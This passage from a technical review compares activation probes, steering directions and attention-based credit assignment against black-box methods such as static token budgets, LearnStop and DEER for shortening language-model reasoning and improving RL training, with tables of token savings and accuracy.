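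Subtracting the length direction shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy. Adding it lengthened the reasoning, and a moderate amount sometimes raised accuracy. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B rose from 61.3% to 67.1% on AIME 2024, but only from 93.7% to 94.1% on MATH-500. The direction works by changing the probability of the marker that ends the reasoning. It seems to trade length against accuracy rather than specifically remove waste. Adding it can still help a developer who wants a more accurate model and accepts that it will use more tokens. In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) also steer to raise accuracy, but they intervene only at uncertain steps.

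To shorten reasoning, Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, steers with a direction that comes from edited text. The method uses a pair of models called a natural language autoencoder: one writes a description of an activation, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. Vitenko trained a pair on Qwen3-1.7B and took one correct solution with 35 paragraph breaks after which the model began to doubt its work, with words such as "Wait" or "But". The description of the activation at such a break often predicts the coming doubt. Vitenko replaced that prediction with one in which the solution simply continues, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and took the difference. The average over the 35 breaks, scaled to length 1, is the direction N. While the model reasons, a program adds it at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens, in proportion to the size ‖h‖ of the current activation:

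h' = h + α‖h‖N

Linear maps between models transfer N to larger Qwen3 models, with a strength α tuned for each. The table shows results for the smallest and largest models.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy without steering (%) | Tokens saved (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K | 90.3 | 45.8 | −0.82 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH-500 | 91.2 | 31.3 | −3.05 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 128 competition problems | 50.0 | 14.1 | −7.0 |
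| Qwen3-235B | 400 other MATH questions | 99.2 | 35.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 128 competition problems | 83.4 | 22.5 | −5.6 |

Random directions of the same size did not shorten the small model's answers, so the shortening comes from what N represents. A direction computed in the usual way, by subtracting averages, shortened answers by 20.1% on MATH-500 and lowered accuracy by 1.45 points, both smaller changes than with N. On easy questions, a one-line request for concise solutions shortened answers nearly as much as steering did.

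Steering reduces accuracy more on harder problems. In MATH-500, accuracy did not fall on the easiest of the five difficulty levels, but it fell by 8.2 points on the hardest. This is probably because some of the doubts were useful. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and similar shifts were about half as frequent in responses where the probe's confidence was high throughout, which suggests that they often reflect real uncertainty. A direction that suppresses doubt at every paragraph break removes useful checks along with unnecessary ones. Vitenko tried to separate the two. A probe could predict fairly well whether the model was about to make a check that would correct a wrong answer, but two attempts at more selective steering did not improve the trade-off between tokens and accuracy.

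Vitenko also fine-tuned other models on steered chains of thought. In that experiment the output of steering does enter training, as generated text.

### Where these methods break

A probe trained on one kind of problem may not work on another. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. On MATH, a probe trained on MATH had an AUC of 0.84 and an average calibration error of 0.03, while one trained on logic puzzles had an AUC of 0.74 and an error of 0.19. A probe trained on the math problems in GSM8K had an AUC of only 0.56 on the logic puzzles.

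A probe can still rank answers fairly well on a new task even when its confidence scores are poorly calibrated. On AIME problems, the probe trained on MATH had an AUC of 0.76, but its calibration error rose to 0.28. A developer who keeps the threshold at 0.85 can no longer expect about 85% of the accepted answers to be right, and has to choose a new threshold using labelled examples from the new task.

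Later results look better, with some qualifications. Boppana and colleagues trained a probe on MMLU and used it on GPQA-Diamond. Training it further on 19 GPQA-Diamond questions made almost no difference. But both benchmarks are multiple choice with four options, and the transferred probe was overconfident with GPT-OSS. Datta and colleagues found that one general probe did about as well as a separate probe for each task. That probe was trained on examples from all of those tasks, so the result doesn't show that it would work on a new one. Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with one short answer. Scalena and colleagues point out that long tasks that use tools may have no single final answer, and perhaps no commitment boundary.

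An answer can also look settled when it isn't. Vitenko let Qwen3-1.7B reason until it gave the same forced answer at four paragraph breaks in a row, then compared ways to continue. Compared with letting the model finish, returning the settled answer at once lowered accuracy by 13.7 points, and closing the reasoning and letting the model write out its answer lowered it by 3.9 points. Letting the model continue under steering shortened the remaining reasoning by 75% and changed accuracy by −0.3 points, with an uncertainty of about three points either way. The drops in accuracy are consistent with the work on the commitment boundary, which identifies the boundary afterwards, by comparison with the model's eventual answer. A rule applied during reasoning can't make that comparison, so it will sometimes stop at a temporary answer.

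Finally, a model may keep reasoning after an early exit. Many early-exit methods insert the marker that normally ends the chain of thought, so that the model moves on to its answer. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that some models go on reasoning in the answer and later write a second end marker. On five benchmarks, they tested DEER and another method, which stops the reasoning when trial answers agree. Averaged over the benchmarks, a second marker appeared in 23–34% of QwQ-32B's responses and 16–28% of R1-Distill-14B's, depending on the method, but in fewer than 3% of Qwen3-14B's. The affected answers were typically at least twice as long as the others, and with QwQ-32B often more than ten times as long. On MATH problems, R1-Distill-14B never wrote a second marker when it had ended its reasoning by itself, but it did in about 40% of responses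 when the exit had removed more than nine tenths of the reasoning.

Koh and colleagues suspected that the model gave too little attention to the inserted marker. When they added a constant to later tokens' attention scores for the marker, the continued reasoning mostly disappeared. Among the 99 MATH responses from R1-Distill-14B that had shown the problem, the share with a second marker fell to 19%, and the answers were less than half as long. Accuracy on those 99 also fell, from 91.9% to 79.8%, so the continued reasoning had probably helped. Accuracy on the other 401 problems rose by about three points, leaving overall accuracy roughly unchanged.

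Both methods in this study use the model's outputs to decide when to exit, but the problem starts when the marker is inserted, so an exit triggered by a probe could cause it too. SpecExit inserts the same marker. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by returning an answer the model has already written, and Boppana and colleagues avoid it by reading the answer from the probe. If a method lets the model write its answer after a forced stop, the saving has to be calculated from the tokens in both the answer and the chain of thought.

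## How much of the saving remains after comparison with black-box methods?

The savings from early exit and steering are mostly gross figures, which don't subtract what a developer could have saved without reading activations. A probe's contribution is only the saving beyond that amount.

### Black-box ways to shorten reasoning

The simplest black-box method is a static budget. When the model reaches a fixed token limit, a program closes the chain of thought and has the model answer. This takes no training and only one interruption. Some developers build in similar controls. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have settings for reasoning effort, and Qwen3 lets users set a thinking budget directly, as Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) note in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*.

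Other methods adapt to the question. A program can interrupt the model at intervals, have it write a provisional answer each time, and stop when several answers in a row agree. It can also look at how confident the model is. DEER requests its trial answers where the reasoning changes direction, and stops if the model gave their tokens high probabilities. A newer method, EntroCut, uses entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

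H = −Σ_v p_v log p_v

Here p_v is the probability of token v. H is near zero when the model is almost certain of the next token. Computing confidence and entropy requires the output probabilities as well as the text.

Reinforcement learning changes the model instead of interrupting it. The reward favours short correct answers, typically in a form such as

reward = c × (1 − β n / n_max)

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of tokens in the rollout, n_max is the maximum length, and β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. Take β = 0.5, a maximum of 10,000 tokens, and four correct rollouts of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. Their rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which GRPO turns into advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Without the penalty, all four advantages would be zero, so the penalty lets the model learn from questions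 it always gets right. A wrong answer earns nothing however short it is, so the model can't raise its reward by giving up early.

S-GRPO and AdaptThink train models to reason less without needing to read activations. S-GRPO cuts rollouts at random positions and gives higher rewards to earlier exits that still produce a correct answer. AdaptThink trains a model to skip the reasoning on easy questions.

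### Comparing methods at equal risk

To keep accuracy comparable, Dong, Qin and Shah limited how many questions early exit may lose. It loses a question when the model would have answered correctly after full reasoning but answers wrongly because a program stopped it. The lost-correct risk is the share of all questions lost in this way:

R = P(full reasoning is right and the early answer is wrong)

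Their example is a problem they gave to Qwen3-32B. The ages of Darrell and Allen are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and the model has to say how old Allen will be in 10 years. The right answer is 109. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and the team asked for provisional answers along the way:

| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
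| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

A budget of 512 tokens gives the right answer using about half the tokens. A budget of 256 gives the answer 112, which is wrong. A rule that stopped after two matching answers would also get the question wrong, because the first two answers are both 99, which is Allen's age now.

Early exit sometimes gets a question right that full reasoning gets wrong, because it stops at a correct answer the model would later have abandoned. The drop in accuracy is the lost-correct risk (the share of all questions that full reasoning gets right and early exit gets wrong) minus these gains, so it can't exceed that risk.

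Dong and colleagues set the risk limit at 5% for most of their results. They tested each candidate rule on calibration questions with known answers. If a rule lost k of n questions, they calculated how likely it would be to lose k or fewer if its true risk were 5%, and accepted the rule only if this probability was 5% or less. Even a rule that loses no questions needs at least 59 calibration questions to pass, because 0.95^59 is about 0.049. They then chose the accepted rule that used the fewest tokens and measured its saving on separate questions. They repeated this for 50 random splits of the questions into calibration and test halves.

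### A hidden-state rule against two black-box rules

The team compared three kinds of stopping rule on Qwen3-8B. The first was a static budget. The second, LearnStop, collects provisional answers at up to 14 points in the reasoning and feeds eight features into a small classifier. These features are all black-box information and include the tokens used so far, the probabilities and entropy of the current answer, whether it repeats earlier answers, and how often words such as "wait" occur in the reasoning. The third, HiddenStop, is a linear probe on the last token's activation at the same points, and the model writes an answer only when the probe signals a stop. The team trained both classifiers on 500 questions to predict whether stopping would be safe, meaning that the model would not lose a correct answer by stopping.

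| Tokens saved at a 5% risk limit (%) | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenStop (reads activations) | 14.1 | 18.9 |
| Static budget | 13.7 | 31.1 |
| LearnStop (reads provisional answers) | 25.2 | 26.0 |
| Increment of HiddenStop over the better black-box rule (points) | −11.1 | −12.2 |

HiddenStop saved tokens on both MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, but its increment was negative on both. The size of the deficit is uncertain. Over the 50 divisions, excluding the most extreme 5% of results, the increment ranged from −21.9 to +1.3 points on MATH-500 and from −23.8 to +1.3 on MMLU-Pro.

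Comparing HiddenStop with whichever black-box rule turned out better is slightly unfair, because a developer doesn't know in advance which rule that will be. The team therefore tested a procedure that chooses between the two black-box rules using only the calibration questions. It saved 21.5% on MATH-500 and 30.1% on MMLU-Pro. HiddenStop's increments over this procedure are −7.4 and −11.2 points, respectively.

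These figures assume that the server keeps the processed reasoning in memory, so a provisional answer adds only the few tokens the model writes. Without this cache, the model has to reread the whole chain for every provisional answer and again to resume reasoning. If each reread token counts as a quarter of a written one, LearnStop with 14 points saves nothing. HiddenStop then saves 9.5% on MATH-500 and the static budget saves 7.1%, an increment of +2.4 points. On MMLU-Pro the increment is still negative, at −7.8 points.

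The positive increment depends on an input price that a user of probes is unlikely to pay. A quarter is a plausible price at a commercial service that bills for input, but its customers can't read the activations that probes need. On a developer's own server, processing existing text is much faster than generating new text. When Dong and colleagues switched the cache off, LearnStop took at most 4% more time per generated token than full reasoning. With the cache on, average response times fell in proportion to the tokens saved.

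### Static budgets are strong competitors

The static budget did well beyond these two tests. Dong and colleagues compared it with LearnStop in 15 combinations of model and task, using four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On average, the static budget saved 20.5% of tokens and LearnStop saved 22.7%. Using calibration questions to choose between the two saved 23.7%.

They also tested rules that use a single signal, such as the confidence or entropy of the provisional answer. Even with a choice of four such rules, a developer saved less than with a static budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. Models are sometimes confident in a wrong answer that further reasoning would correct. To stay within the risk limit, a confidence rule therefore needs a very high threshold and rarely stops early, whereas a static budget shortens every long chain regardless of the model's confidence.

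Which black-box rule saved more depended on the task. On mathematics questions without answer options, LearnStop saved 10.4 to 17.0 points more than the static budget with the two Qwen3 models. On MMLU-Pro, the static budget saved 4.4 to 14.3 points more than LearnStop with all four models. In 8 of the 15 combinations, the better rule also changed at least once as the risk limit rose from 5% to 20%. The team tested HiddenStop only at 5%, so its added saving over the black-box rules could differ at a looser limit.

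Like probes, black-box rules have trouble with new tasks. When the team moved them to another task without recalibration, the static budget and LearnStop each exceeded 5% risk in 18 of 44 cases. A static budget calibrated on GSM8K lost 22.6% of the questions on MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, because GSM8K needs much shorter reasoning. Recalibrating on the new task brought the average risk below 5% in every case. Poor transfer therefore doesn't put probes at a disadvantage to these rules, but probes still need calibration data.

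### Training the model to reason less

AdaptThink is a different kind of competing method because it changes the model's weights. Dong and colleagues compared a released 7-billion-parameter AdaptThink model with stopping rules on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model it was trained from. The savings in this table include tokens in the final response.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the base model (%) | 89.0 | 89.0 | 57.7 |
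| AdaptThink: tokens saved (%) | 36.4 | 56.3 | 19.6 |
| AdaptThink: accuracy (%) | 90.4 | 89.9 | 56.7 |
| Best stopping rule: tokens saved (%) | 19.6 | 24.9 | 28.5 |
| Best stopping rule: accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 86.8 | 55.9 |

The best stopping rule was LearnStop on GSM8K and a static budget on the other two benchmarks. On mathematics, AdaptThink saved about twice as much as the best rule and was more accurate than the base model. On MMLU-Pro it saved less. It also gave wrong answers to 9.5% of the questions there that the base model had answered correctly, above the 5% limit for the stopping rules. Its accuracy was only one point below the base model's, so it must have correctly answered about 8.5% of the questions that the base model had got wrong (both percentages are shares of all questions). Some of these changes may be chance, because the two models wrote separate chains of thought and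 even a single model gives different answers when it tries twice.

The team did not run HiddenStop on this base model, so the comparison doesn't show how much a probe would add, but it raises the standard a probe has to meet on mathematics. On MATH-500, a probe that only matched the best stopping rule would save 31 points less than AdaptThink. Fine-tuning takes more computation than fitting a probe, but a developer who already trains a model by reinforcement learning can add a length term to the reward with little extra computation. The team ran the stopping rules only on the base model, so we don't know whether a probe could shorten AdaptThink's reasoning further.

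### An audit of ten methods

In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested Thought Calibration and TERMINATOR, two hidden-state methods more developed than HiddenStop's simple probe, along with eight black-box methods. Thought Calibration uses linear probes on the steps of the reasoning. TERMINATOR adds a transformer layer that decides at every token whether the final answer has appeared, and it stops the reasoning when most of the last ten decisions are yes. The team ran all the methods on five open models. For each question, they recorded one full chain of thought and replayed it to every method, so differences between chains couldn't favour any of them.

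Their efficiency score, Target-Integrated Token Efficiency (TITE), uses two reference points. One is the accuracy a₀ of the model when it answers without reasoning. The other is an oracle that knows the right answers and picks, for each question, the smallest budget from a fixed set that gives a correct response. Its accuracy is a_H and its average token use is C_H. For a method with accuracy a and token use C,

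TITE = G × E, G ≈ (a − a₀) / (a_H − a₀), E = min(1, C_H / C)

G is the share of the possible accuracy gain that the method achieves, and it stays between 0 and 1. E compares the method's token use with the oracle's. For example, Gemma 4 E4B solved 27.8% of coding problems without reasoning, 44.3% with the oracle and 41.3% with DEER, so DEER's G is 0.82. DEER's TITE was 0.286, which implies an E of about 0.35, or almost three times as many tokens as the oracle used.

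The table gives TITE for the hidden-state methods, DEER and EntroCut. The last column is the score of the better hidden-state method minus that of the best black-box method in the audit, which is sometimes one not shown in the table.

| Tasks | Model | TERMINATOR | Thought Calibration | DEER | EntroCut | Hidden-state minus black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and science | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.401 | 0.404 | −0.164 |
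| | gpt-oss-20b | 0.089 | 0.216 | 0.381 | 0.380 | −0.165 |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.079 | 0.019 | 0.223 | 0.269 | −0.190 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.077 | 0.042 | 0.193 | 0.207 | −0.130 |
| | R1-Qwen3-8B | 0.012 | 0.159 | 0.331 | 0.354 | −0.195 |
| Code | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.232 | 0.468 | 0.286 | 0.297 | +0.165 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 0.051 | 0.104 | 0.074 | 0.098 | −0.037 |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.045 | 0.046 | +0.017 |
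| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.015 | −0.048 |
| | R1-Qwen3-8B | 0.029 | 0.044 | 0.026 | 0.025 | −0.014 |

On mathematics and science, DEER and EntroCut beat both hidden-state methods on every model. The hidden-state methods mainly failed by stopping too early. With R1-Qwen3-8B, TERMINATOR's average accuracy was 28.6%, compared with 74.9% for full reasoning and 29.7% for no reasoning.

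On code, Thought Calibration scored higher than DEER and EntroCut on all five models, though the difference was large only with Gemma. There it solved slightly fewer problems than DEER (38.7% against 41.3%) but, judging by its TITE, used only about half as many tokens. It makes sense that activations would help on code, because a probe doesn't need the model to write a provisional program. Such a program takes about 600 tokens, and the first 20 are usually imports and function declarations, which give little indication of whether it will work.

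TITE doesn't hold accuracy fixed, so these differences aren't strictly increments. A method can score well by using very few tokens while losing accuracy that a developer would want to keep. On Qwen3.5-4B, for instance, Thought Calibration has a small advantage on code, but it solved 32.3% of the problems, compared with 42.4% for full reasoning. The same caution applies to black-box methods, because EntroCut had the best score on mathematics and science with that model despite losing ten points of accuracy.

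TITE also counts only generated tokens and leaves out the computation in TERMINATOR's extra layer, which slightly favours TERMINATOR. *TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) reports that this layer slowed generation by 10.8% with Qwen3-8B.

### Why TERMINATOR did better in its developers' tests

Nagle and colleagues reported much better results for TERMINATOR than the audit did. They tested it on four Qwen3 and Ministral models and four benchmarks, and compared it with DEER, Thought Calibration and Dynasor, which stops when provisional answers agree. In 14 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, no competing method had both higher accuracy and shorter outputs. On a sample of MATH-500 questions, TERMINATOR reduced the average response time of Qwen3-8B from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds, including the time for the extra layer.

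Nagle and colleagues trained TERMINATOR on mathematics, code and science, and used a second language model to find where each final answer first appeared. But Nguyen and colleagues trained both hidden-state methods on mathematics alone and labelled the exit points by their own procedure, so the audit is a hard test for those methods on science and code.

But training on mathematics alone probably doesn't explain TERMINATOR's failure. Three of the five benchmarks in the mathematics and science group test mathematics, and an average accuracy of 28.6% suggests that it failed on some of those too. When Nagle and colleagues trained the method on one kind of task and tested it on another, it tended to stop later than usual, whereas in the audit it stopped too early. The new labels or the different models may be responsible. Either way, a method is less useful to developers if its performance depends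 this much on its training.

Nagle and colleagues' main comparison also didn't include a static budget. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a static budget usually beat rules based on one signal, so doing better than DEER or Dynasor doesn't show a saving beyond what black-box methods achieve.

### Do activations contain more information?

Some studies test only whether activations predict a correct answer better than the outputs do. The evidence for activations is stronger in these studies than in the results on savings above.

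David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained linear probes on Qwen3-8B's activations as it worked on 1,500 MATH problems. After four reasoning tokens, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUC of 0.84. A predictor using next-token entropy and text length reached at most 0.59.

The baseline is weak because four tokens of text contain almost no information about the question. A black-box predictor could also use the question itself, and models get hard questions wrong more often. After four tokens, the probe's AUC was 0.84 overall, but 0.77 among easy problems and 0.72 among hard ones, so part of the overall figure came from telling easy and hard problems apart. David also limited answers to 512 tokens, whereas in Dong and colleagues' runs the same model averaged about 4,300 tokens of reasoning per MATH-500 problem. Many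 of the answers that David counted as wrong may have been unfinished, in which case the probe was partly predicting length.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) dealt with several of these problems. It used a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. Kirin had the model solve logic puzzles, read its activations over the first 48 tokens of each answer, and kept only answers that had not stated a conclusion by then. The table shows how well different predictors separated answers that turned out right from those that turned out wrong.

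| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the tokens written so far | 0.515 |
| Simple word-frequency classifier reading the question and the 48 tokens | 0.641 |
| Probe on the activations | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuned language model (DeBERTa) reading the same text | 0.770 |

The probe's AUC was 0.243 higher than that of token probabilities and 0.117 higher than the simple text classifier's, but 0.012 lower than that of the fine-tuned classifier, DeBERTa, a difference too small to be meaningful. A text classifier is a black-box method, so this experiment gives no clear evidence that the activations held more usable information than the text. However, DeBERTa's result depended heavily on how the answers were labelled. When Kirin labelled each answer by the first conclusion it stated instead of the last, DeBERTa's AUC fell to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777.

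For a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, Kirin added features of the question, such as the number of steps in the proof. These features and the token probabilities together reached 0.681, and the activations alone reached 0.683. Combining all three gave 0.734, but the improvement was not statistically clear.

Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, which controls for difficulty. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, while token probabilities and question features did so in 52%. So the probe detected something about the reasoning itself. But the simple word-frequency classifier reached 75%, so the information was also in the text.

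*Reasoning Theater* fits this pattern. On recall questions, forced answering revealed the final choice early, as the probe did. Reading the activations avoided an extra query, but a black-box method could obtain the same information.

### Why a better signal may not save more

A probe can predict success well and still be a poor guide to when to stop. In the age problem, a perfect predictor of the final result would have predicted from the first token that Qwen3-32B would get it right. But stopping before 512 tokens would have given a wrong answer, because the model needed those tokens to reach the right one. This difference may help explain why David's probe had an AUC of 0.84, while HiddenStop, which had to predict whether it was already safe to stop, reached only 0.69 on the same model and similar problems.

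A probe that waits for a correct answer can predict accurately and still miss savings, because it lets the model continue on questions the model will get wrong. Stopping early on these questions does not reduce accuracy, and their reasoning chains are often long. A static budget cuts all long chains, which contributed 12.3 to 19.8 points to its saving on MMLU-Pro. Dong and colleagues measured the effect on probes by training LearnStop to predict whether the current answer was correct, instead of whether stopping was safe. Its saving on mathematics with the Qwen3 models fell by 3.6 to 9.7 points. Several early-exit probes predict correctness, so changing their training label might improve them without any new finding about the model.

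A strict accuracy requirement also makes a probe's worst errors matter more than its average quality. Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions and can lose at most 50 correct answers by stopping early. If a probe gives very high scores to 60 wrong answers that more reasoning would correct, any threshold below those scores loses too many, so the developer has to set it higher, where the probe stops few chains. Those 60 errors hardly change the AUC, because it averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers.

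The better signal can only add savings that the static budget does not already achieve. Its advantage should be largest where some questions need far more reasoning than others. On GPQA-Diamond, one in ten of the questions that the Qwen3 models answered correctly had no stable answer until at least 5,800 tokens. A static budget has to allow for these questions, and it saved only 4.0% with Qwen3-8B and 4.7% with Qwen3-32B, while LearnStop saved 11.0% and 19.2%. A probe would therefore have more room to improve on the static budget here than on MMLU-Pro, but it would still have to beat LearnStop. Dong and colleagues did not test HiddenStop on this benchmark.

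### How far the negative results reach

HiddenStop is one kind of linear probe, tested on one 8-billion-parameter model and two benchmarks. Dong and colleagues tried other layers and added features, but no version saved more than 16.6% on MATH-500 or 22.0% on MMLU-Pro. Every version read a single token at each point. Linear probes of this type failed in *Reasoning Theater*, where attention probes succeeded, so an attention probe trained to predict safe stopping might do much better than HiddenStop. To match the best black-box rules at the same risk, it would have to save another 11 percentage points on MATH-500 and 12 on MMLU-Pro.

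The tests also cover only small open models, with at most 32 billion parameters, and mostly questions with short answers. Short answers favour black-box methods because a provisional answer takes few tokens to write and is easy to compare with the previous one. Long programs, proofs and reports take many more tokens and are harder to compare. Thought Calibration's advantage on code with Gemma is the clearest sign so far that probes could save more than black-box methods on such work, but it comes from one small model, and accuracy was somewhat lower than with DEER.

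## Does reasoning interpretability improve training itself?

If a finding about reasoning improves training, the gain stays in the model's weights, unlike the savings from early exit and steering.

Recent work is split fairly evenly between training methods that directly use a signal from inside the model and findings that only inform researchers. Of the four studies that propose such methods, two use attention patterns to weight the loss, one adds a loss term computed from activations, and one computes the reward from activations. All four teams tested their methods on models with at most 14 billion parameters. A fifth method, which selects rollouts by their gradients, is a borderline case. Three other studies report findings, either about what reinforcement learning changes in a model or about what a supposed "good reasoning" feature measures.

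### Giving some tokens more credit

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. In a correct solution, the comma after "therefore" gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. Deciding which tokens should get more credit is called credit assignment.

*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong et al., 2025) used the attention maps of Qwen3-4B to find important tokens. Some attention heads attend mainly to nearby tokens but reach further back when a new phrase begins. Others pick out "anchor" tokens that many later tokens attend to, such as definitions and intermediate results. The team multiplied the advantage at these tokens by 1.5 during reinforcement learning. In the strongest version, when an anchor was highly predictable from the preceding words, they moved part of its extra advantage back to the token that introduced it.

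On Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to reach a target, this raised accuracy from 52.6% with ordinary GRPO to 63.1%, a gain of 10.5 points. Giving the bonus to random tokens reached 55.0%. This control is needed because multiplying 40% of the advantages by 1.5 also makes the average update 20% larger. Giving the bonus to tokens where the model's next-token entropy was high reached 57.7%, which is 5.4 points below the full result.

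An overlapping team, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, replaced these separate attention measures with a calculation of how information passes from the question to the answer. Their method, FlowTracer, works as follows:

1. Sample and score a group of rollouts, as in GRPO.
2. Run the model once over each question and its rollout, and average the attention maps from the middle third of the layers. W_ik is the attention that token k pays to an earlier token i.
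3. Work backwards from the answer to find how much of each token's influence reaches it: h(i) = Σ_k W_ik h(k), with h = 1 at the answer.
4. Rescale the connections so that the flow out of each token adds up to 1 and only routes to the answer count: W'_ik = W_ik h(k) / h(i).
5. Spread one unit of flow over the question's tokens and pass it forward: f(k) = Σ_i f(i) W'_ik.
6. Multiply the advantage by 1.5 for the 40% of tokens with the most flow, then update the model.

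Suppose two later tokens, A and B, attend to token i with weights 0.2 and 0.3, and their influence on the answer is 0.5 and 0.1. Then h(i) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13. About 77% of the flow from i goes through A, although B has the larger attention weight on i.

To test whether the flow scores reflect how much tokens influence the answer, the team blocked attention to a fifth of the tokens partway through solutions to grade-school problems and let the model continue. The answer changed in 45.9% of cases when they blocked high-flow tokens, 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for low-flow tokens.

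The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training, with responses limited to about 1,000 or 8,000 tokens. The last column compares FlowTracer with the best of the three black-box options.

| Model and limit | GRPO | Random tokens | High-entropy tokens | FlowTracer | Increment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 1,000 | 37.1 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 39.4 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, 8,000 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 44.5 | 48.6 | +3.8 |
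| Qwen3-8B, 1,000 | 39.4 | 39.6 | 40.5 | 43.4 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8,000 | 50.3 | 50.9 | 49.2 | 52.5 | +1.6 |

With Qwen3-8B at the shorter limit, the team also tested stronger competitors. The best was CAPO, which uses a language model to judge the steps of the written solution and reached 41.4%. Measured against CAPO, FlowTracer's increment falls from 2.9 to 2.0 points, half its gross gain of 4.0. FlowTracer's extra pass and flow calculation add only 2.1–4.5% to the time of a training step.

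Even 2.0 points may be an overestimate. The team chose the 40% share and the multiplier of 1.5 by experiment, and the results depend heavily on both. Qwen3-8B reached only 40.1% with the top 20% of tokens and 40.2% with the top 60%, both below its score with CAPO. With a multiplier of 2, Qwen3-4B fell to 33.3%, below its score with ordinary GRPO. The random and high-entropy versions used the settings chosen for FlowTracer, and the high-entropy version might do better with settings chosen for it.

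Much of the gain also comes from tokens that are easy to find in the text. When the team gave the bonus only to high-flow punctuation, line breaks and similar tokens, Qwen3-4B reached 38.8%, about three quarters of the way from 37.1% to 39.4%. They still used flow to choose among these tokens. The comparison doesn't include the obvious black-box substitute, which would reward punctuation and line breaks without calculating flow.

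It also omits VinePPO, which measures credit directly. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) explains that VinePPO stops at a point in the response, samples several continuations and averages their rewards. If two of eight continuations succeed, the expected reward at that point is 0.25, so a rollout that ends correctly has an advantage of 0.75 there. This method needs only the model's outputs, but many more of them, because the model has to write new continuations for every point being evaluated. FlowTracer's strongest claim may be that it gets a rough version of this information from a single pass.

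### Selecting tokens by entropy

The high-entropy baseline in these experiments is a mild version of the idea. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, went further and trained only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. In Qwen3-8B's chains of thought, these tokens are often words such as "however", "suppose" or "since", where the reasoning can go in several directions. Low-entropy tokens mostly complete a word or a formula.

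Their baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, leaves out questions whose rollouts are all correct or all incorrect. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | All tokens (%) | Top 20% by entropy (%) | Gain (points) | Increase in response length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | +0.5 | 37 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | +3.0 | 61 |
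| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | +4.1 | 24 |

Entropy selection barely helped the 8-billion-parameter model, the largest size at which these studies tested attention-based credit. FlowTracer's increment over entropy selection was therefore measured at the sizes where entropy selection is weakest. At 32 billion parameters, entropy selection alone gained about as much as FlowTracer did on Qwen3-8B, though the comparison is approximate because the two studies used different benchmarks and response limits. We don't know whether attention-based credit would add anything at that size. Entropy selection also lengthens responses, which makes the trained model more expensive to run.

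Entropy is also easier to obtain, because training already computes the output probabilities, whereas fast implementations of attention never store the full attention map. Li and colleagues had to keep an extra copy of the model, running slower attention code, to extract the maps. Google DeepMind's interpretability team warned about this kind of infrastructure burden.

### Activations in the loss

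Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, compared correct rollouts for the same question at the token just before the boxed final answer. The last-layer activations there were similar but not identical, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.84, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The team's method, Hidden-Align, adds a loss term that pulls them closer together:

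loss = DAPO loss + 0.001 × (1 − average cosine similarity between correct rollouts)

The extra term is based on the idea that correct solutions should reach the same internal state whichever route they take. It has no effect when a group has fewer than two correct rollouts.

Hidden-Align raised average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks from DAPO's 37.4% to 41.2% with Qwen3-1.7B, from 52.0% to 58.2% with the 4B model, and from 60.3% to 65.7% with the 14B model. These gross gains of 3.8 to 6.2 percentage points are larger than FlowTracer's, though the baselines differ.

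The main comparison includes no black-box substitute, so it is unknown how much using the model's internals adds. A natural substitute would be a term that makes the correct rollouts' next-token probabilities at the same position more similar. The model computes those probabilities directly from the last-layer activation, so this term might have much the same effect.

### Activations as the reward

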